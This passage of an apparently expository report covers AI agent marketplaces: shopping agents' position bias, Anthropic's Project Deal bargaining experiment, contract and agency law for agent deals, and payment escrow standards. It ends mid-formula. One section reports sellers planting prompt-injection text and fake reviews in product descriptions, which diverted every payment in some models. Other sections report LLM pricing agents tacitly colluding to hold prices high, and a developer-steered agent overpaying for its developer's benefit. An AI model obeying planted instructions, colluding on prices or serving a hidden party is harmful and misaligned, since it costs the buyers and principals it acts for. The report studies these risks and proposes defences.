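Shuffling the list stops sellers from gaining sales through their position, but it doesn't make a biased agent choose well. An agent that always takes the first offer in a shuffled list chooses at random, and in the example it still pays $100 on average. A stronger safeguard is to have the agent choose twice, with the order reversed the second time, and to use a simple rule such as the lowest price if the two answers differ. This doubles the computation needed for each choice. The operator should also shuffle only offers that meet the buyer's requirements, and keep the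 list short, because welfare fell when agents were shown 100 results.

An operator that shuffles results gives up the income it could earn by selling the top places, so it has an incentive not to shuffle. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates platforms and sellers that exploit shopping agents' biases, but it assumes that position affects agents' choices far more than price and quality together. Kireyev's results suggest that this holds for some small models but not for most others.

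### Sellers' text that steers the buyer

A seller can also influence a buyer's agent through the product description. In Microsoft's market, some businesses added fake awards and reviews, or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, planting text that looks like an instruction to the agent. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, and only the most aggressive injections worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, prompt injection could divert every payment to the business that used it.

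Milder text can also sway an agent's choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products and added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the sentences looked equally strong at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. At the top of that range, a seller could charge about $121 for a $100 dataset and still win half the orders. The main model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so current agents may respond differently. An operator that repeats the test has to show each pair in both orders, because an agent that always picks the first option will also choose each product half the time.

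Buecheler and colleagues point out that an agent isn't necessarily making a mistake when it responds to a claim that a product is popular, since a real best-seller may well be the better product. A market operator would therefore do better to publish its own sales counts than to ban all such claims.

Guarding against planted instructions requires a stricter rule. The program that can pay should never read a seller's free text. The operator could require sellers to enter the price, number of rows, file format and delivery time in fixed fields, which ordinary code can compare with the buyer's requirements. If the buyer needs something from the description, a second model with no access to money could read it and answer fixed questions, such as whether the data include weekends. A planted command could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't order a payment.

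Microsoft's results show the need for such a separation, but not how well it works. In *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend several layers of defence, including limits on what an agent can pay. A $100 spending limit would cap the loss from a successful injection, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying from the wrong seller. Fixed fields don't stop a seller from entering false figures, or stop false news from misleading trading agents. They also lose some of the benefit of letting agents talk, which Bansal and colleagues expect to create value because a business cannot list every version of what it sells.

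### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining over real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees at its San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. In interviews of less than ten minutes, they told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could intervene.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real, although participants learned this only after a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

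Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

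These estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding opportunities. The report also found that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. This $5.55 gap needs even more caution, because it is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, perhaps because the two groups bought different things.

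Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Because 1 and 7 meant unfair to opposite sides, some complaints may have cancelled out in the averages. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain hard had no detectable effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

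A market among colleagues who volunteered to trade second-hand goods is a poor test of how agents handle dishonesty, because a seller who misdescribed a snowboard would have had to face the buyer at the office. One participant asked Claude to be "nice and not a haggler", an instruction few companies would give a purchasing agent. All the agents came from one developer and its own staff were the customers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how satisfied the public would be. The finding about hard bargaining is also unsettled. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which Anthropic cites, found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

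### Telling principals how good their agent is

A principal who cannot tell that an agent is losing money has no reason to replace it. Kireyev's hotel test suggests that the differences persist among newer models. Given the same options, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, at $393. Part of the gap arose because Phi-4 Mini gave more weight to reviews. But the principal may not value reviews as highly, and the weight they get can change when a principal switches to a cheaper version of the same model. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 a night for one more point in a hotel's review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano would pay about $500.

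An operator could test every agent on a standard set of purchases and sales, then tell the agent's principal the average price it paid, how often it met the requirements, and how often it took the first option. These results would be more useful than the model's name alone, because performance also depends on the agent's instructions and tools. The operator should not show the results to counterparties, since a seller that knows it faces a weak bargainer will hold out for a higher price.

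No experiment has yet tested whether principals act on such a report. The operator would have to rerun the tests each time an agent's model or instructions changed, and the report could widen the gap if only some principals can afford a better agent.

Disclosure should also cover whom the agent serves. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* distinguishes agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform lends to its customers. A platform's agent may never show users a competitor's product, and most would not realise it.

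### How sellers' agents keep prices high

Fixed prices would protect weak bargainers, because everyone would pay the same price. But sellers' agents would then set those prices, and the agents can keep them high without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a standard model of four sellers with similar products. The table scales the model to datasets that cost $60 to make and gives each seller's profit per round per 100 potential buyers. At the competitive price, about $80, no seller can gain by changing its own price. The monopoly price, about $123, is what a single owner of all four sellers would charge.

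| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $123 | $1,210 | $1,210 |
| A cuts to $90, rivals stay at $123 | $2,050 | $470 |
| All charge $80 | $490 | $490 |

Seller A gains $840 in the round when it cuts its price. If its rivals respond by dropping to the competitive price, it then earns $720 less per round than if it had left its price alone, so two rounds of retaliation more than cancel the gain. An agent that expects retaliation will keep its price high, and so will its rivals. This behaviour is hard to prosecute because antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

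Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs using Q-learning, which learn by trial and error, can learn to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Garra (2026) notes in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that such programs often needed long training. Fish and colleagues first reported in 2024 that GPT-4 agents reached high prices quickly without being told to cooperate. When the researchers rewound some simulations and added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes, the agent charged more. Lee cites evidence from real markets in a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). Margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

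Results from 2026 vary widely by model. Lee put four agents in each market for 200 rounds. Markets of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, markets of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents 72%, and markets of agents on a DeepSeek model 24%. Agents on GPT-5 nano captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), GLM-5 with its reasoning mode on reached higher prices than any other model or group of people tested, so better models may make the problem worse.

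An operator can't assume that sellers will compete just because there are four of them or because they use different models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that differences between agents and a larger number of sellers lower prices, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. That fell to 10% when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. With five sellers it was 3%. But three sellers priced 36% above the competitive level, and pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices. Lee found that mixing models did not reliably lower prices, and the Haiku markets stayed close to monopoly profits with four sellers.

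### Bringing prices down

Garra compared three remedies in a market with two sellers, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty, deducted from profits, that grew as overcharging continued. The third was another seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The table again scales the prices to a $60 cost.

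| Rule | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $104 | $88 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $95 | $88 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | $90 | $88 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | $80 | $83 | 0 of 7 |

In all of these runs, the agents had instructions not to take actions that undermine profitability. When their instructions instead included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more, they charged about $84 without any remedy. The wording of a seller's instructions had a larger effect than the warning or the penalty, but an operator can rarely see or choose that wording. This ranking is tentative because it comes from one model and seven runs per condition.

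In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) also found that penalties reduced collusion more than a written ban did. In their market, two firms chose how much to produce of several goods, and could collude by each leaving one good to the other. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban had no reliable effect. The rate fell to 5.6% under published rules with automatic sanctions, which a separate program applied based on market results.

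Penalties are harder to apply outside a simulation. Garra could calculate the competitive price because he had set the costs and the demand. An operator in a real market has to estimate a seller's costs, and if it gets them wrong it may fine the seller for an honest price. The operator could avoid this by adding a seller of its own, but it would then have a motive to favour itself. Making it easier for outside sellers to join is safer, although the operator has to weigh this against the identity checks that keep cheats out.

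The operator can also limit what sellers' agents see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could sustain high prices when they set a price every round using a full history that included their rivals' prices. Agents that used summaries of their own profits and updated only occasionally moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) also found that the outcome depends strongly on the data the algorithms use.

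Sealed offers would therefore stop sellers from waiting for one another's bids and make a price cut harder for rivals to notice and punish. However, buyers lose a public record of what others paid, and sellers can still pose as buyers to collect quotes.

### Auditing prices

An audit can detect high prices that these rules fail to prevent. Since the operator rarely knows sellers' costs, it needs a test based on their conduct. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes checking each seller's "swap regret", the extra profit it could have made by charging a different price every time it charged a particular one. Suppose a seller charged $123 in a hundred rounds and would have earned more at $90 in those rounds, given its rivals' prices. A competitive seller would have noticed and cut its price, so one that keeps charging $123 is either pricing badly or avoiding a price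 war.

The test needs a lot of data. An auditor needs about four times as many rounds to detect half as much regret, or to audit a seller that tries its least-used price half as often. The test would therefore suit a busy market for web requests better than one where a seller closes ten deals a month. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, suggest a quicker method in which the auditor freezes each seller's pricing program and tests how it would respond to various prices, looking for patterns of punishment. They tried this only on Q-learning programs, and a seller could submit one program for the audit and run another.

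Any audit that examines one seller at a time can also miss coordination between sellers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, show that agents built on the same model can move together, at the expense of the other side of the market, while each one's prices look competitive on their own. They recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market. An operator that gives each principal one pseudonym can already do part of this by treating all of a principal's agents as one seller. It would also need to record which model each agent runs on and inspect how its owner has set it up, since Bichler and colleagues found that the model and its instructions do not determine prices by themselves. Sellers will regard much of this information as a trade secret, so the auditor should not be a competitor.

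## Making an agent's agreement legally binding

Suppose the two agents settle on $100 for the dataset, and one principal then refuses to perform. A court would have to decide whether a contract exists, who is party to it, whether an error or a broken spending limit releases anyone from it, and who pays for the loss. Statutes from the early years of e-commerce deal fairly well with the first two questions, but they help much less with errors when both sides are machines.

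### Whether a contract exists

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance from people who mean to commit themselves, but when two programs trade, nobody may know that a deal exists. In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, addresses this problem. Every state except New York has adopted this model statute. Section 14, in the Massachusetts Legislature's version (*Automated transactions; contracts*), lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. An electronic agent is any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review, and the law firm Proskauer thinks AI agents arguably qualify. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

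The United Nations' trade law commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template, which has no force until a country enacts it. Its text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) explicitly include systems whose behaviour is not fixed in advance. Under the Model Law, a court may not reject a contract just because its terms are in computer code or depend on changing data such as a market price.

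These laws leave the rest of contract law in place, so the terms still have to be clear enough to enforce. Agents that haggle in plain language can leave doubt about whether they have made an offer. If a seller's agent writes "I could probably do $95 if you take the full year", a court might or might not treat that as one. An operator can avoid the problem with a rule that only a signed order in fixed fields counts as an offer or an acceptance. The entry rules should also record that every principal agrees to trade electronically, because UETA applies only to parties who have agreed to do so.

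### Whose contract it is

Attribution is the legal rule that treats an agent's act as the act of a particular person or organisation. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A signed mandate is good evidence of this. Under the official comments, the program is a tool and its user is responsible for the results. E-SIGN requires attribution but contains no test for it.

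Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's acts, and the rules of a marketplace that both have joined count as such an agreement. Without one, an act is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. UNCITRAL's factors for identifying this person include who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. In the dataset order, the principal set the goal and the limit and will receive the data, so the contract is the principal's rather than the developer's, even if the principal knew nothing of the individual steps or finds the outcome surprising.

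It is harder to tell whom a sub-agent represents. If the buyer's agent hires an inspector that belongs to another firm, the inspector's report on the samples is that firm's work. But when the inspector spends $30 of the buyer's money on samples, the seller may reasonably think it is dealing with the buyer. The operator can settle this by requiring every order to identify the principal it commits, by name or by a pseudonym that an intermediary can trace.

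Sellers have more need to know who the principal is when the agent is software than when it is a person. A seller can't judge whether it wants to do business with a principal it doesn't know about, which *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls the "disclosure problem." A human agent who conceals the principal usually becomes personally liable on the contract, so the seller at least has someone to sue. If an AI agent conceals its principal, the seller has nobody to sue until the principal is identified.

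### When an agent exceeds its limit

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as brokers and employees. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked, and implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent has $100 to send a document overnight. Choosing a $95 courier over a $75 one may be reasonable, but an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally, which an AI agent can't do because it has no money of its own.

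Most lawyers do not regard software as an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US case law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. This classification matters when an AI agent with a $100 limit agrees to pay $130.

| What happened | If the agent is the buyer's tool | If the law treats it like a human representative |
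|---|---|---|
| The seller could not see the limit | The buyer owes $130 | The buyer probably owes $130, if its conduct made the agent's authority look sufficient |
| The seller had seen the limit | The buyer owes $130 unless the law of mistake releases it | The buyer owes nothing unless it later approves the purchase |
| The buyer learned the price and used the data anyway | The buyer owes $130 | The buyer owes $130, because using the data counts as approval |

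Showing the seller the limit on an agent's authority protects the buyer in court but weakens its bargaining position. The market operator can avoid this trade-off by keeping the limit hidden and checking the order against it before the deal becomes final. The seller then learns only whether the order passed.

Later approval is called ratification. A principal who learns the important facts and then accepts the benefit is bound by the whole contract, as if the agent had been authorized from the start, so the buyer cannot keep the dataset and pay only $100. Silence can also count as approval if a principal who knows about the purchase would be expected to object.

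Ratification is hard to apply when no person reviews the purchase. If a second program feeds the dataset into the buyer's pricing system overnight, the buyer has used the data without learning the price. It is unclear whether that would count as approval, since ratification depends on what the buyer knows. An operator could notify the buyer of any purchase above the agent's limit and keep the data locked for, say, 24 hours while the buyer decides whether to reject it. This is practical for a dataset due on Friday but not for a web request that the seller answers immediately.

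### Errors when both sides are machines

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo some errors they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order can cancel it if they notify the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and have not benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract.

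The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that this rule lets people cancel their own agents' purchases if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The wording only weakly supports that reading, because the individual must have made the error while dealing with the other side's machine. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. The user typed nothing wrong, and the agent dealt with the shop. Companies can't use the rule because they aren't individuals, so it doesn't help when both sides are machines acting for businesses.

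Another part of section 10 can apply to a deal between two machines. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid being bound by a transmission error that the other would have caught by doing the same. A market operator can use this by writing an error check into the market's rules. For example, each agent might have to send the total a second time, in dollars, and compare it with the other's figure. If a $100 order arrives as $10,000 because a program confused cents with dollars, and only the seller's agent skipped the comparison, the buyer could cancel. The rule fits less well when an agent makes a bad decision and transmits it correctly.

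Every other error falls under the general law of mistake. In most US states, a party that made a serious mistake about a basic assumption of the contract can cancel it if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party had accepted the risk. Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out when they enact the rest, sets a similar test for automated acts. The other side cannot rely on such an act if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the principal did not expect it.

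A seller that receives $10,000 for a $100 dataset would probably lose under this test, while one that receives $130 would probably win. UNCITRAL intends the article to cover interference by third parties as well as programming errors. A seller that plants an instruction in its product description to make the buyer's agent overpay would also lose, since it knows why the agent paid. But if an outsider planted the instruction and the seller had no reason to suspect it, the buyer bears the loss.

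### Quoine v B2C2

These tests depend on what the other side knew, which is an odd question when the other side was a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it with its own software. B2C2 was a trading firm whose program continuously offered to buy and sell. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set the program to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when the exchange showed too few orders to calculate a price from. The market price at the time was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

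In April 2017, a technical oversight at Quoine stopped its software from placing new orders, and the market in ether and bitcoin nearly emptied. Quoine's systems then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the normal price would have been about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

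B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible. Quoine had posted a document on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the courts held that the document had not become part of its agreement with B2C2. Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two customers had traded by mistake and B2C2 knew it.

Four of the five appeal judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. The programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the majority looked to the knowledge of the person who had programmed them. They asked whether Boonen, at any point from writing the program to the trades, had known or expected that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and had meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he had not. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly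 assumed the exchange would never trade for them at such a price, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He reasoned that such a trader would have seen at once that a price 250 times the normal one resulted from a serious malfunction, so he would have allowed the reversal. He thought it made little sense to decide the case solely on Boonen's state of mind long before the trades, since using a computer removes the human who would otherwise have noticed the problem.

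Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to Mance's view, because its test is what a reasonable person in B2C2's position ought to have known. But it does not make clear whether that person is assumed to be watching the trade as it happens. Any contrary agreement between the parties also overrides the article, and under Quoine's terms completed orders were irreversible. A rule for cancelling erroneous trades is therefore of little use unless every participant has accepted it before trading starts.

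### When no programmer chose the price

The majority's test is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. Suppose a seller's agent lists the $100 dataset for $1 by mistake. The buyer's agent writes in its log that the price is probably an error and buys at once. The developer who trained the model knew nothing about this dataset, and the principal only asked for hotel price data costing no more than $100. A court looking for a human who foresaw the mistake would find nobody, and the buyer would get the dataset for $1. Under this test, a principal would do best by giving vague instructions and not asking what the agent is doing.

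A court could instead treat what is in the agent's log as known to the principal, as it usually does with what a human employee knew. This would cover the $1 purchase. But a log may omit what led the model to buy, and the rule would reward developers whose agents log less. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind based on the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges because national laws differ so much.

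Mance's test depends on whether an honest trader who saw the offer would have recognised the mistake. It is the better fit for AI agents because it can be applied without a log or a programmer. However, its outcome is uncertain in closer cases. A dataset priced at $1 is an obvious error, but one at $60 might be on sale, and a seller could use the test to escape a price it merely regrets. An operator can reduce this uncertainty by setting a cutoff in advance, for instance by allowing cancellation within an hour if the price was less than a fifth of the recent average. Stock exchanges have similar rules.

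### Who pays for the harm

Once attribution has settled whose contract it is, other law determines who owes damages. If the seller's agent promised data worth $150 and delivered data worth $60, the usual measure of damages is the $90 difference. The seller can't avoid liability by blaming its software. Air Canada tried a similar defense after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

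The principal may then want to recover the loss from the developer. The Model Law does not affect such claims, so they depend mainly on the developer's terms of service. Proskauer found that the terms of early agent products disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to cover claims against the developer. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that are hidden on a website or grossly unfair. If the terms are enforced, the user bears the loss, even when only the developer could have fixed the fault.

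Developers also try to prevent disputes with confirmation prompts, limits on purchase size and logs of what the user authorised. For agents that make hundreds of small trades, a hard limit is more useful than a prompt for each trade, since it caps the principal's loss regardless of the developer's terms.

Outsiders harmed by agents' deals have more difficulty getting compensation. In a cascade of cancelled orders, a labelling firm may lose its income because of agents it never dealt with. It would usually have to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract. The EU's 2024 product liability law treats software as a product, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses. Preventing the cascade would therefore protect such firms better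 than a right to sue.

Businesses can agree in advance how to divide the risk. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved. An operator that writes its own terms should at least cover attribution, errors, spending limits, the maximum each side can owe, and where disputes go, for example to arbitration.

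### Agency law, software design or legal personhood

Scholars disagree about how far the law should change. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) proposes adapting the law of agency. She argues that an agent's developer is a "shadow principal", with lasting but partly hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Agency law has no adequate way to deal with such a party. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys at the higher price because its developer has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

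Making developers liable for every purchase would go too far, because they don't write the user's instructions and their influence is incomplete, as Lee acknowledges. A narrower rule would make the developer pay when it steered the agent for its own benefit. In the example, it would owe the user $25. Such steering would be hard to prove, because a preference learned in training may leave no record and an agent can have good reasons for choosing the more expensive seller. An operator could help by requiring developers to disclose any payments they receive from sellers.

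In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose using agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They reject applying it directly because legal penalties do not deter software. Much of the protection would come from application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed channels through which one program makes requests of another. For example, a shop's API can prevent an agent from placing orders above a certain size. They would also train models to be loyal to users and have agents explain their actions so that users can stop or reverse them.

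This is sound advice for preventing losses, and much cheaper than litigation. But a court will still have to decide who pays when the software fails. An API also restrains only the agents that use it, and some shopping agents click through ordinary web pages as a person would.

A more radical proposal is to make agents legal persons. Desai and Riedl cite Goldstein and Salib, who argue for economic rights for future AI systems with human-level abilities. As Hadfield and Koh noted, suing an agent does little for a victim unless the agent has assets. Legal personhood could also encourage recklessness. Suppose an owner puts $500 into an agent that is solely liable for the harm it causes, and a risky strategy would earn $200 but has a 10% chance of causing $10,000 of losses to others. The expected harm is $1,000, but the owner's expected loss is only $50, so the strategy looks profitable to the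 owner. If it goes wrong, the victims recover only $500 of their $10,000 in losses.

Compulsory insurance or a minimum deposit that grows with the agent's trading would reduce the risk that the agent has too little capital to cover its liabilities. But an owner can already put an agent's business into a limited company, which can hold assets, sign contracts and be sued. The company may also have too little capital, but courts have long experience with that problem. UNCITRAL regards automated systems as tools without legal personality. The case for giving agents legal personhood would be stronger if they regularly operated with no identifiable owner, although it would then be unclear who should fund the deposit.

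The tool approach is the most workable for a market opening now, because it gives each counterparty a person or firm to hold responsible and needs no new statute in most of the United States. The operator can borrow from agency law by honouring limits that the other side has seen, and use software to enforce the rest.

### Entering a site against its owner's wishes

An agent may also trade on a platform whose owner does not want it there. In the leading case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon alleged that the assistant violated the site's terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent. Its claims relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and the Californian counterpart.

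According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's site in March 2026, after finding strong evidence that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on how the hacking law applies to AI agents.

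Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user, with the assistant's help, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably had not broken the hacking laws. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The ruling was preliminary and left open claims based on contract or other wrongs.

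The court also warned that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for a company whose servers contact the site directly. Agents that trade around the clock usually run on servers rather than on a user's laptop, so the decision offers them much less protection than it offers Comet.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It had also just begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify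 itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the assistant cannot see passwords.

Amazon would have a straightforward claim against customers, who have agreed to its conditions, but few shops want to sue their customers. To succeed against the developer, Amazon would have to show that the developer had also accepted the conditions or had wrongfully led customers to break them. The August ruling does not decide whether a purchase by an unwelcome agent is valid. Under the usual rules of attribution, it would be the customer's purchase, and the shop could cancel it only if the shop's terms allowed that.

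An operator that wants to keep some agents out should therefore write the restriction into terms that both principals and developers accept, and enforce it by refusing orders without a recognised key. It should also give permitted agents their own API, so they have no reason to pose as human customers.

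## Holding payment until the work is verified

The buyer of a $100 dataset can have a valid contract and still lose the money, because suing the seller costs more than $100. Controlling when the seller gets paid is cheaper than suing. Instead of paying when it orders, an agent can put the money in escrow, which pays the seller only after somebody has checked the work. Escrow helps only if that check is accurate enough, and a short calculation shows how accurate it has to be.

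### Paying immediately with x402

With x402, an agent requests something from a seller's server, and the server replies with a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. According to Cloudflare, a third party called a facilitator usually checks the signature and sends the transfer to the blockchain, but never holds the money. Coinbase, where x402 began, says payments settle in about a second, and it charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month. The protocol's two most common payment types are irreversible, so a buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send the money back. MPP, a similar standard from Stripe and the Tempo blockchain, has no dedicated refund procedure either, according to its document *Refunds*.

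This is reasonable for a 32-cent web request, but on the $100 order it leaves the buyer unprotected against a seller that takes the payment and does nothing.

Changing the order of payment and work only moves the risk between buyer and seller. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, ran the x402 reference software and deliberately introduced faults. In both test cases, the server went unpaid when it did the work before the payment had settled, and the buyer paid for a failed service when the server collected the money first.

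*Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) added an escrow option to x402 in May 2026, building on an existing payment protocol from the blockchain Base. The buyer's money stays in escrow until a designated party releases it to the seller or cancels the payment, but somebody still has to decide whether the seller has earned it. Refunds are possible for a period after the money is released.

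### The stages of an ERC-8183 job

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, has an evaluator judge whether delivered work meets the conditions for payment. The evaluator can be a person, a program or an agent. In the meantime, the money is held by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves funds by fixed rules. Mao and colleagues report that the proposal was a response to more than $3 million of trades without escrow between agents on the Virtuals platform, although nobody has audited that figure.

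| Stage | Where the $100 is | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the buyer | The parties set a price, and the buyer funds the job or cancels it |
| Funded | In escrow | The seller submits a reference to its work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | In escrow | The evaluator approves or rejects the work |
| Completed | With the seller, minus any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected or expired | Back with the buyer | Nothing |

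Once the deadline has passed, anyone can trigger a refund of a funded or submitted job. A seller that delivers perfect work on time therefore gets nothing if the evaluator does not respond, and the buyer may already have the file. An operator can reduce this risk by having the seller deliver an encrypted file and releasing the key to the buyer only when the escrow pays out. The deadline should also leave time to replace an evaluator that does not respond.

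The standard allows the buyer to be the evaluator. This is convenient when the parties trust each other, but it lets a dishonest buyer take the data, reject the work and get a refund. Crapis and colleagues warn that an evaluator can approve or reject arbitrarily and that the standard has no procedure for disputes.

The sample code published with the standard has two weaknesses that an operator should fix. It pays the optional evaluator fee only on approval, which gives the evaluator a reason to approve bad work. The fee should be the same whether the evaluator approves or rejects the work. The standard also requires the buyer to state the expected price when funding the job, but the code omits this check. Without it, a seller could raise the price just before the buyer's payment arrives, up to whatever amount the buyer has allowed the contract to take.

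Some jobs also don't fit these stages well. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant pointed out that an investment job has two linked parts, opening a position and later closing it, while the standard allows only one submission and one verdict per job. Another asked why a satisfied buyer cannot release the money without waiting for the evaluator. This option would speed up most honest trades at little risk, because the buyer would be giving up only its own money.

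### How large a stake has to be

Let *P* be the price, *S* the seller's stake and *c* the cost of honest work. The evaluator rejects bad work with probability *p* and good work with probability *q*. A rejected seller loses both the payment and the stake. An honest seller then earns on average

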